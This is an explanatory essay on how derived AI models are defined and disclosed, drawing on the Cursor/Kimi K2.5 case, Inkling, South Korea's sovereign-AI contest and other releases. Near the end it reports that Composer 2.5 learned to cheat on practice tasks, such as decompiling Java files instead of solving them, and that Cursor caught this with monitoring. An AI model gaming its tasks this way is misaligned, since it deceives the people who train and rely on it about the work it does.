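# Disclosing the base model, training changes and safety tests of fine-tuned AI products

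## How AI products are built on existing models

Many AI products run on a general model that one company spent heavily to train and another company trained further for a narrower job, such as writing software or reviewing contracts. The second company sells the result, usually under a different name, and the buyer may deal only with that company. People disagree on how much the second company should have to disclose about which model it started from, what it changed, and how it tested the finished model for safety.

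A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1.04 trillion of them. A *base model* is a trained model whose weights a developer uses as the starting point for further training, and a *derived model* is one that starts with those weights and is then changed in some way. Composer 2, the coding model inside the American code editor Cursor, is derived from Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot is the upstream developer and Cursor is the downstream one. A derived model can itself serve as a base, so a model may have a *lineage* of several steps.

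### From first training to sale

The chain behind Composer 2 begins with Moonshot's pretraining of Kimi K2.5. *Focusing on Fine-Tuning* (Ohm, 2024) describes pretraining as training a very large neural network on massive amounts of data to give it general abilities, such as producing fluent language. In 2024, Ohm put the cost of pretraining at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He put the cost of *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model for a task, a style or a set of rules, at anything from a few dollars to millions. At the pretraining stage, only Moonshot knows what went into Kimi K2.5 and what was filtered out.

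Moonshot then released the weights. A model whose weights anyone can download is an *open-weight model*, whether or not its maker also publishes the data and code. "Open source" is a stricter label, since the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires detailed information about the training data. A release often comes with a *model card*, a document that describes how the model was made, its uses and its limits. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, the card is on the download page and often names the model it was built from. A *system card* is usually longer and focuses on safety. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described, among other things, how outside experts had tried to get dangerous advice from the model. Once the weights are public, any laboratory can test the exact model that a downstream developer will start from, but it can't inspect the training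 data unless the upstream developer publishes them.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor compared three Chinese open-weight models to build on: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The team tested how much each model knew about programming, how accurately it could reconstruct a file after a long series of edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. None of these tests concerned safety. Kimi K2.5 won only the knowledge test, scoring 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 won the other two. The team chose Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. They deliberately ignored how well the models worked as agents, acting by themselves over many steps, because later training can change those abilities drastically.

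The next step was *continued pretraining*, in which Cursor trained the model further on a large body of data, mostly code, with the same objective as the original pretraining. Cursor used most of the computing power on sequences of 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), then extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. Cursor has not disclosed exactly what the data contained. DeepLearning.AI, in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, also lists the added training data as undisclosed for the successor model, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same base.

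Cursor then applied *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model made its attempts in copies of real Cursor sessions. The team rewarded correct code, good style and clear communication, and penalised clumsy use of tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. The model also developed unintended habits, like leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and the team sometimes added rewards to correct them. Nobody could have found these habits by testing Kimi K2.5, because they arose in Cursor's training.

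The combined effect was large on Cursor's own benchmark of software tasks, where Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. That is 8.6 points above the 65.1 that Cursor measured for Kimi K2.5 with its own software, but only 0.7 points above the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported.

A third company, Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other firms, ran the model during reinforcement learning. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes to the weights and Fireworks's machines used them to rebuild the model, so Fireworks could know the base model as well as Cursor did. Moonshot described this access as "part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

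Customers know the least about how a product was built. Someone who picks Composer 2 from a menu sees its name, its price and whatever Cursor chooses to publish. Cursor's technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the base model, but it came out only after outsiders had reported the connection.

Companies can also draw on another firm's model without using its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (Wu, 2026), a survey for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the example of Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The company used several open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, to generate text for Inkling's first round of fine-tuning, and based Inkling's architecture largely on DeepSeek V3's. It did not use the weights of Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek V3, so Inkling is not a derived model of either.

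### Why companies start from someone else's model

The most obvious reason to build on an existing model is cost. A company that starts from Kimi K2.5 avoids the cost of pretraining and can spend its money on the one skill it wants to sell. It also saves time. According to Wu, the American legal AI company Harvey built its model Tenet on Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 in about two months of specialised training, using some 1,750 simulated legal work environments. Harvey reports that Tenet fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as Kimi K3, and about 20% more tasks in drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts. These are a vendor's results for its own product, but they show why a firm with specialist data might prefer adapting a model to building one.

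Holding a model's weights also gives a company more control. It can run the model on machines of its choosing and keep training it, whereas a company that rents access to a closed model depends on the seller's prices and terms. Hugging Face (2026), which has an interest in the matter because it hosts most of this activity, adds that open weights let governments adapt a model to local data under their own laws and run it on domestic hardware.

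Many of these base models are now Chinese, chiefly because the best open-weight models have been Chinese. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows new releases closely, wrote at the end of July 2025 that the Chinese laboratories' lead had become "undeniable" that month. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, find that Chinese models took the lead in performance earlier, in late 2024, and that adoption followed. They tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and looked at the new derived models that developers uploaded each month. The share built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Nearly all of that share was built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, which comes in many sizes, including small ones that are cheap to adapt. Meta's Llama, the most popular base for part of 2024, fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Still, two large American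 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, drew far more downloads than is typical for their size.

The origin of a base model has become politically sensitive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly raised the suspicion that Chinese laboratories work with "stolen materials", and the Chinese government has objected to American threats to restrict Chinese models, according to CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that the borrowing goes both ways: American firms accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models, while prominent American developers build products on Chinese ones.

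### Counting derived models

Estimates of how many derived models exist vary widely, depending largely on what is counted. In August 2026, Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026), while Hugging Face's count that month, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448. In March, Hugging Face had reported 113,000 for the Qwen family and over 200,000 for all models with a Qwen tag.

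*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, December 2025) defines a derived model as one built from another model's weights through additional training, merging with other models, or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). Sharing an architecture or code is not enough. The researchers, several of whom work at Hugging Face, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the site between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per model per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Because Hugging Face's records often omit details such as a model's parent, trained annotators also labelled by hand 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads.

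Within it, 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) of an existing model, 16% to models made by continued pretraining and 4% to quantized copies. Together, these made up about two fifths of downloads. About 7% went to models that were at least two rounds of derivation from the original, so naming only the immediate parent would reveal only part of their lineage.

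The study found that Chinese organisations had overtaken American ones, with 17.1% of downloads against 15.8% for models less than a year old between August 2024 and August 2025. Both shares are much smaller than the 70% that Lambert and Brand report, partly because the study covers image, speech and classification models as well as chatbots, and partly because it evidently attributes each download to whoever uploaded the file. The top developer in its ranking for that year, with 16.4%, is lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other people's models. A Qwen model repackaged by this group would not count as Chinese, so the share of downloads that trace back to Chinese weights may well be higher than 17.1%.

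Longpre and colleagues also found that openness about training data had declined. Models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. For a derived model, the annotators looked only at the data its own developer had added, so the decline is not solely due to the companies that made the base models.

These counts depend on someone having documented each model's parent. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes tracing each download back through the listed parents to a model with no known parent. If nobody has documented a derived model's parent, the uploader gets the credit as if the model were original, so the 41% is more likely too low than too high. The counts also cover only what people share on one website. They leave out products like Composer 2 if their makers never upload the weights, and a company that downloads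 a base model once and then serves millions of customers counts as a single download. No comparable count exists for commercial products, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one without disclosure.

### Three separate disclosures

A rule could require downstream developers to disclose their base model, training changes or safety tests. These disclosures differ in cost and in what they are useful for.

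One disclosure is the base model's name and version, such as "Kimi K2.5". The developer normally knows these already and can state them in a line. Readers can then look up the base model's licence, its model card and the tests that others have run on it.

A change record describes what the downstream developer did to the base model, in what order and with what measured effect. Cursor's technical report is a fairly full example. It covers the stages of training, the rewards and the resulting scores, but describes the added data only in general terms. A record this detailed takes more work to write and can give competitors useful knowledge.

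The last is the safety evaluation of the finished model, which tests whether it does or enables harm rather than how well it performs its tasks. For a coding model, testers might check whether it will write malicious software on request or delete files it has no permission to touch. The main expense here is the testing, which the developer must run on the derived model after training ends. A company could publish the results without naming its base model, or name the base model at launch without having run any safety tests.

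## What counts as a derived model

A rule requiring companies to disclose what their derived models are based on would first have to define "derived model", a term people use in at least three senses. In the narrowest sense, a model is derived if its training started from another model's weights. In another, derivation is a matter of degree, depending on the share of total training computation that went into the base model. In the broadest, any reliance on another model counts, including training on text that the other model wrote. Composer 2 is a derived model in all three senses, and Inkling only in the broadest.

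### Inherited weights

Longpre and colleagues used the weight definition to count downloads. Under this definition, a model is derived if its training started from another model's weights, however much those weights change afterwards. A developer that builds on Kimi K2.5 starts with Moonshot's weights instead of the random numbers it would use to train a model from scratch. Cursor's reinforcement learning could alter every weight in the model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* also describes extra layers that Cursor trained from random values, which predict several tokens ahead so that the product responds faster. Composer 2 is still derived from Kimi K2.5 because the rest of the model started there.

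Merged models and compressed copies count as derived models. A model does not count if it shares only a design, a training method or some training data with an earlier model.

The definition also sets no minimum amount of training, so a few minutes of fine-tuning produces a derived model just as months of training do. A minimum would be easy to exploit. In *Can a derivative of non-open-source AI be considered Open Source AI?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant pointed out that a fine-tune can change a model only marginally. If so slight a change made the result legally independent of the original, model licences would be pointless, because anyone could escape a proprietary model's terms by adding a tiny amount of training. Developers could avoid a disclosure rule in the same way.

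Under this definition, the developer always knows whether its model is derived, since someone on its team had to load the base model's weights. But a yes or no doesn't show how much of the base model remains. The same participant noted that fine-tuning preserves a lot of what the network learned and may lose some of it.

### Share of training compute

Compute share looks like a way to fill that gap. VentureBeat reported that Cursor cited this measure in March 2026, after a developer found the base model's identifier in the product's network traffic. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute used to produce Composer 2.

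If *B* is the compute that went into the base and *A* is the compute that the downstream developer added, then the base's share is

*B* / (*B* + *A*).

If the base model's compute, *B*, is one quarter of the total, Cursor added three times as much (*B* / (*B* + 3*B*) = 1/4). For Composer 2.5, Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total, according to its *Composer* page. The base made up the other 15%, so Cursor's added compute, *A*, was 85/15, or about 5.7, times *B*. Both products start from the same saved copy of Kimi K2.5, so *B* is the same for both. Cursor therefore nearly doubled its added compute between the two releases, assuming it counted compute the same way each time.

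The 15% covers two earlier models, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's chart assigns 7.5% to each. Kimi K2.5 is itself a derived model. NVIDIA's documentation describes it as continued pretraining of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The base's share is therefore 15% if *B* covers everything up to Kimi K2.5, but about 8% (7.5 divided by 92.5) if *B* covers just the step from Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.5.

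Other accounting choices could also lead two honest companies to report quite different shares for identical models. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the model's attempts at problems rather than into updating its weights, and a company could count those attempts or leave them out. It could also include or omit failed runs and the computing used to generate training data. For *B*, it has to rely on the upstream developer's figures or estimate it.

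Even an exact figure would not measure how much knowledge or behaviour a model inherited. Cursor's page describes Composer 2.5 as an open base with "proprietary intelligence" and cites the 85% figure as support, but the description doesn't follow from the figure. Cursor's share of the compute was productive because Moonshot's came first. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, and a model with random weights would practically never write a working program to reward.

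A unit of compute also doesn't produce the same amount of change at every stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a coding model may make hundreds of tool calls before it receives a single score, so each score takes a lot of compute. The updates are also small. According to Cursor's technical report, the compressed changes from one training step took up a few gigabytes, for a model with about a trillion weights. This suggests that a company can use a lot of compute without changing much of the model. It doesn't prove that Composer 2 stayed close to Kimi K2.5, because small changes add up over a long run.

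A broad change in behavior can also take very little compute. In a demonstration in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, Inkling fine-tuned itself never to use the letter "e", a change meant to affect nearly every sentence it wrote. The job took 96 training steps and about 27 minutes. Pretraining had used 45 trillion tokens, so the base model still accounted for practically 100% of the total compute.

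Composer 2's test results show that the one-quarter figure is a poor measure of inherited skill. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3 in Cursor's own set-up and Composer 2 scored 61.7, so the base model's score was 77% of Composer 2's. The same calculation gives 59% on Cursor's private benchmark and 88% on SWE-bench Multilingual. These ratios are crude because some points are harder to earn than others, but they vary from test to test and none is close to 25%.

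Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. Several studies cited in Cursor's report argue that it mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while making those solutions less varied. On that view, Composer 2 had most of its abilities before reinforcement learning began. But Cursor found that the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during training, which suggests that it learned to solve some new problems. The compute share would be the same under either view.

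A company that has used a lot of compute to further train a model has had more opportunity to change it, which is a reason to expect more testing from that company. European Union guidance sets a threshold for this added compute at one third of the original model's training compute.

### Dependence of any kind

The broadest definition covers any model whose developer took weights, design, or training text from another model. Inkling is a good test of this definition because Thinking Machines Lab has described what it took from other models.

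The company states that it trained Inkling from scratch. The model has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. It uses a *mixture-of-experts* design, largely following DeepSeek V3, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has two experts that are always active and 256 others, from which the router picks six for each token. The rest of the design departs from common practice in several places. For example, Inkling uses a different method for tracking the position of words and has no separate encoder for images or sound. The company also trained the parts that handle images and sound from scratch.

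Thinking Machines Lab used the text from Kimi K2.5 and other models after pretraining, in the first round of fine-tuning. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using more than 30 million attempts at problems. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the Kimi data in the "final training phase", which could suggest that Kimi K2.5 directly shaped the finished product. The company says the data came at the start of that phase and that training on it used a small fraction of the compute. This limits the data's influence but doesn't rule it out, because reinforcement learning starts from the behavior the model already has.

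Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* model card discloses none of this. It describes the training data as public, acquired from third parties, or "synthetically generated or augmented", and it names Kimi and DeepSeek models only in benchmark comparisons. The weight definition would not require the company to add anything, since Inkling has no base model. Under the dependence definition, the company would have to name Kimi K2.5, the other models that generated text, and probably DeepSeek V3.

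The dependence definition has no natural limit. Thinking Machines Lab also used automated graders to score Inkling's answers, and the grading model influences which answers the trained model learns to give. Cursor used earlier versions of Composer to set up the practice environments for later ones. Web text now includes a lot of AI writing, which no developer could trace to its source. If all of this counted, practically every new model would be derived from dozens of others, and the label would no longer distinguish Composer 2 from a model trained from random weights.

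A rule could still require a company to name the models it deliberately used to generate training data. The company knows which models these are and could list them easily in one line, and readers could use the information. These teacher models belong under a separate heading from the base model, because a base model passes on its weights, including any flaws that nobody has noticed, while a teacher model can pass on only what its outputs convey.

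### South Korea's argument over "from scratch"

In January 2026, South Korea had to apply these distinctions to decide which teams stayed in a government AI contest. The government had announced the contest, called the Independent AI Foundation Model project, in June 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Five teams were competing by the first evaluation: Naver Cloud, NC AI, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. The project was meant to reduce reliance on foreign technology, so a modified foreign model would not qualify however well it performed. According to Digital Today, people in the industry took "from scratch" to mean carrying out the whole process independently, from collecting the data to designing the model and its training algorithms.

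Naver's entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, could handle images and sound as well as text. Its *vision encoder*, the component that converts an image into numbers the rest of the model can process, came from Alibaba's Qwen. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reported that outsiders compared the encoder's weights with those of Qwen's and found a cosine similarity of 99.51%. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and separately trained encoders would not be nearly identical. Naver admitted using the component.

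Naver argued that the encoder was peripheral. A representative called it "a kind of tool" that Naver could later replace with its own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. Naver also told the government that it had its own encoder and had made only minimal use of Qwen's. On 15 January, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that LG AI Research had come first and that Naver had failed the "sovereignty" requirement and would not advance (Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026)). According to The Asia Business Daily, the government said teams could use open-source technology but had to show that they had reset the weights and retrained them on their own data. Naver had used Qwen's encoder weights unmodified. The government did not consider Naver's explanation because it arrived after the evaluation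 had begun.

In effect, the government applied the weight definition to each component with no minimum, while Naver argued that the borrowed part was small. Naver had a point about size. In *Kimi K2.5*, Lockwood puts that model's image encoder at around 425 million weights, about 0.04% of the 1.04 trillion in the rest of the model. But every image the model receives has to pass through the encoder, so if the encoder misreads a certain kind of picture, a model that relies on it will probably misread it too.

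Critics also complained that the organisers had never clearly defined "from scratch", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Responds to AI Model 'Proprietary' Controversy*. The complaint seems fair, since the industry's understanding and the government's test lead to different results. Inkling, for example, would pass a test of whether the weights were reset, but would be unlikely to pass one that required a team to do all its own design, because the design of its expert layers comes from DeepSeek V3. It is also unclear whether text generated by Kimi K2.5 would count as a team's own data.

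Naver lost its place in the contest because of a strict test for derivation. If the same test had been part of a disclosure rule, Naver would only have had to add the line "image encoder: Qwen". This is a good reason to define derivation broadly enough to cover individual components when the only consequence is having to name them.

### Other hard cases

The definitions give different answers in several other situations that a rule would have to deal with.

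| Case | Inherits weights? | Base's share of compute | Depends on another model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Yes | Almost 100% | Yes |
| Merge of two models | Yes, from both | Almost 100%, split between them | Yes |
| Third-generation derivative | Yes, through the whole chain | Falls with each round of training | Yes |
| Borrowed image encoder | Yes, in one component | Usually very small | Yes |
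| Copied architecture, new weights | No | None | Yes, for its design |
| Distilled model | No | None | Yes, for its data |
| New release from a company's own base | Yes | Varies | Only on the company's own model |
| Product that switches between models | Varies by model | Varies by model | Varies by model |

A compressed copy is easy to classify as a derived model, because rounding changes nearly every weight slightly but all of them still come from the original. Inkling, for example, needs about 2 terabytes of memory in full and about 600 gigabytes in a version that stores each weight in four bits, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Compressed copies matter because many people use them. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These groups would have little to disclose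 beyond the original model and the compression method.

A merge, which combines the weights of two models (for instance by averaging them), has two parents, so a form with a single box for "base model" would not have room for both. Adding up the parents' compute can also count a shared base twice. Suppose two companies each spend 5 units of compute fine-tuning the same base, which took 100 units to train, and a third company averages the results. The two parents' totals add up to 210 units, but the true total is 110. The base accounts for 91% of that, and the company that did the merging for almost nothing. Merges made up only 1.3% of downloads of the most popular models in 2025.

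A compute threshold can exclude every ancestor of a third-generation derivative from disclosure. If a rule covered only ancestors that contributed at least 10% of the compute, Cursor would not have to name Kimi K2 or Kimi K2.5 as an ancestor of Composer 2.5, because each contributed 7.5%. The model would have no disclosed origin, even though its training began from Moonshot's weights. Product names can also mislead readers about lineage. Cursor describes Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 as starting from the same copy of Kimi K2.5, so they are siblings, although their names suggest that one descends from the other.

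Distillation and inheritance can also occur in the same model. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen models started from Qwen's weights and then learned from the outputs of DeepSeek R1. Their base and teacher come from different companies, and naming only one would mislead readers.

Under the weight definition, a laboratory that releases several products from its own unreleased base creates derived models, even though no second company is involved. When it launched Composer 2.5 in May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. If Cursor fine-tunes that model for different products, naming the base will be of little use to customers unless someone also publishes information about it. It would still be worth knowing what changed in training and how the company tested each product. Cursor has also trained Composer on real users' interactions and shipped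 an improved version several times a day. Each version inherits the previous one's weights, but a full disclosure every few hours would be absurd, so a rule would have to specify how large a change requires one.

Finally, a product can offer more than one model. Composer 2 stayed available in Cursor's menu when Composer 2.5 became the default. Both have the same base, so naming that base once would have covered both. If a product switches between models from several companies, no single base would be correct for all of them. The developer would have to list each model with its base, and if the software chooses the model automatically, customers would also need to see which one handled their request.

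## How companies have disclosed their base models

Cursor launched Composer 2 without saying that its base model was Kimi K2.5, and confirmed this only after a developer had published it. When Cursor released the next version two months later, it named the base model at launch. These events are unusually well documented because most of the people involved posted about them publicly at the time. Other companies' disclosures range from including the base model in the product's name to describing it so vaguely that readers cannot tell whether one model started from another's weights.

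### The launch of Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), called the model "frontier-level at coding", gave its prices and listed its scores beside those of Composer 1 and Composer 1.5. Cursor credited the improvement to its first continued pretraining run, which it said provided "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. "Base" here means the model produced by Cursor's own training. Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, so a specialist could have inferred that there was an earlier one, but the post gave no indication of whose it was.

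At least one specialist outlet took the post at face value. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) began as a launch-day article about Cursor's "own AI model". It explained that Cursor needed one because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic while also buying their models. Two days later, the editors added a correction about Kimi above the article.

The original article also repeats Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger's statement to Bloomberg that Cursor had trained Composer 2 exclusively on code and that the model "won't be able to write poems". This can only have described Cursor's share of the training, and the technical report describes even that data as mostly, not exclusively, code. Moonshot had already trained the base model, Kimi K2.5, on trillions of tokens of general text and images. Without the name of the base model, readers could not tell that Sanger's remark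 left out this earlier training.

A developer who posts on X as Fynn published the connection between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 on launch day. According to VentureBeat, Fynn set up a local server, routed Cursor's traffic through it and read the outgoing requests. One request contained the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", filed under Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. In the identifier, "kimi-k2p5" means Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the point, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. The rest is probably a date (17 March), a training step and the name of the faster version. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", correctly identifying the base model but missing the continued pretraining.

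The identifier suggests that Cursor's engineers already labelled the model by its base, so naming Kimi in the launch post would have taken no extra work. Finding the name from outside took some luck, because Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception. Fynn thought the gap in Composer 2, which Cursor soon closed, was probably an oversight.

### The admission and the technical report

*Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reproduces the posts that followed. On 20 March Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 had "started from an open-source base" and said Cursor was following the licence. He said the two models' test results were "very different" because the base accounted for one quarter of the compute. Cursor's later figures support his claim on its private benchmark, but much less on SWE-bench Multilingual. Sanger called the omission "a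 miss" and promised to fix it for the next model.

Moonshot responded the same day with a statement, which Willison reproduces in full, congratulating Cursor and explaining that it accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform. Moonshot called the partnership authorised, which answered the suspicion that Cursor had taken the model without permission. But it did not say what the partnership required, leaving open whether Cursor should have credited Kimi at launch. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution terms at first.

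Cursor formally named Kimi K2.5 in its technical report. Its bibliography cites a web page that the team opened on 24 March, so the report came out at least five days after the launch. Rush's post announcing the report, *A technical report on Composer 2*, names Kimi K2.5 in its second sentence and thanks the team behind it. Fireworks AI, the host, also names Kimi on its promotional page about the project, *Cursor Composer 2*. In early April the launch post included a sentence about the technical report, but its own text still did not mention Kimi, so a customer who read only that post would not have learned what the model was built on.

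The report also contained figures that would have helped Cursor on launch day. On CursorBench, the company's private benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, below both Composer 1 (38.0) and Composer 1.5 (44.2). Composer 2 had therefore gained about 25 points over its base model, whereas the launch post's comparison with Composer 1.5 showed a gain of 17. The Decoder makes a related argument that Cursor could have presented the model as proof that a small team with an open base can match companies that spend billions on their own.

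Sanger's statement gave no reason for leaving the name out, so the explanations below are journalists' inferences. VentureBeat points to Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion, which rested on the idea that it was an AI research company, and to the sensitivity of Chinese technology among American business and government customers. The Decoder thinks Cursor did not want to concede that it could not build a leading model by itself. If investors did care, the effect is hard to see in the company's price. Cursor was discussing a valuation of about $50 billion at the time of the launch, according to The Decoder, and in April SpaceX obtained the right to buy it for $60 billion, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. That deal is weak evidence, though, because SpaceX may have been paying mainly for Cursor's users and their data.

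### Two points on which accounts differ

The Decoder credits Moonshot with the discovery, reporting that the connection came out only after Kimi employees examined the model. But the first public evidence was a screenshot Fynn posted on 19 March, a day before the Kimi account posted its congratulations. Moonshot's staff may well have examined Composer 2 independently.

Accounts also differ on what the "quarter" measures. The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the *pretraining*, but Robinson's words were "compute spent on the final model", which includes reinforcement learning. If Moonshot had supplied only a quarter of the pretraining, Cursor's continued pretraining would have been three times the size of Moonshot's. At similar compute per token, a run three times the size of just the step from Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 45 trillion tokens, as many as Inkling's entire pretraining.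 Nothing in Cursor's technical report suggests a run of that size, so Robinson's wording is more reliable. The figure is still Cursor's own, and Cursor gave no calculation for it.

### Composer 2.5 and the move to Grok

Cursor kept Sanger's promise in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published on 18 May 2026, which names Kimi K2.5 as the base before listing the prices. It also describes several changes in training, including 25 times as many artificially generated practice tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor did not disclose which model generated those tasks.

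Neither Composer launch post included safety results. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes some tests of the model's behavior, such as whether it leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question, but its results section gives scores only for coding benchmarks. That section mentions safety in a note about OpenAI, whose filters refused eight Terminal-Bench tasks, five with GPT-5.4 and three with GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor counted each refusal as a failure. The table has no note on how many tasks Composer 2 refused.

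The Composer 2.5 post comes closer to a safety finding, reporting that the model learned to cheat on some practice tasks. In one case it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an interface instead of working it out. Cursor found these episodes with monitoring tools but did not publish how often the finished product cheats. A customer would need to know that rate before leaving the model to work unsupervised.

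Cursor announced that it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. If that description is accurate, the model has no base to disclose. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as trained alongside Cursor. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), Cursor called Grok 4.5 the first model it had built for more than software engineering. Grok 4.5 is probably the model Cursor announced, or an early version of it, although Cursor's product page for Composer still describes the larger model as in training.

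Axios reported that SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor by then, while Engadget wrote that the companies had yet to reveal whether the deal would end in a purchase or an investment. Ownership affects what a disclosure rule would have to cover, because a rule written for separate upstream and downstream developers no longer applies if a company buys the firm that adapts its models.

Forkast reported that SpaceXAI, Cursor's new partner, released Grok 4.5 with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published later, states that the model received extra training on anonymised data from Cursor users' work. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* directs readers to a model card that covers capabilities and safeguards, which neither Composer launch post did.

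### Humain, Harvey, Cognition and Cosine

Humain, a technology company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, appears to have named its model after the base model. Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, reports that Humain announced humain-m3 on 3 September 2026 and described it as built on the lineage of MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company MiniMax. Humain also disclosed that the model has 428 billion weights and that the main change was further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. It reported that humain-m3 had the highest average score among the models it tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks.

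This announcement is much fuller than Cursor's first one, and Humain probably had less reason to hold back. Its contribution was Arabic, which nobody would have credited to MiniMax, and the base model's reputation helped to sell the result. Developers often release a model in two versions, one straight from pretraining and one trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The phrase "Built on the MiniMax-M3 lineage" does not show which version Humain started from, so readers cannot tell whether MiniMax's own safety training was ever part of humain-m3.

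Harvey published technical details of how it built Tenet on Kimi K3, according to Wu's survey of 27 August 2026. The training took about two months, but Liu reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's complete weights only on 27 July, a month before Wu's survey. Harvey may have had the weights early, spent part of the two months on work that did not need them, such as building the practice environments, or started with an older model and switched. Readers would need a dated list of the training steps, not just the name of the base model, to know which happened.

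Wu also reports that Cognition, an American start-up, and Cosine, a British one, built their main software engineering products by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to Kimi models. Wu does not say which version either company used. Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 have different weights, so a customer who knew only the family name "Kimi" could not look up the right model card or test results. The companies may have been more specific than Wu's one-sentence summary.

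Liu writes for the Global Times and Wu for Xinhua, both Chinese state media. These outlets have an interest in showing that foreign companies build on Chinese models, and little reason to report on safety testing. Their articles are good evidence that these base models were publicly known by late summer 2026, but poor evidence that the companies published no safety results.

### Releases from a laboratory's own base

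Laboratories that do not release their weights also build new products on their own earlier models. Knowing which model a product was built on still helps readers judge which earlier test results might be relevant, but the laboratories' documents can make the base model hard to identify.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) introduces it as the latest in a family of models and states that it "extends Grok 4.5". The training section begins with pretraining on public, internal and licensed data, as if Grok 4.6 had been trained from scratch. A reader could reasonably conclude that the two models share a design and a method but no weights.

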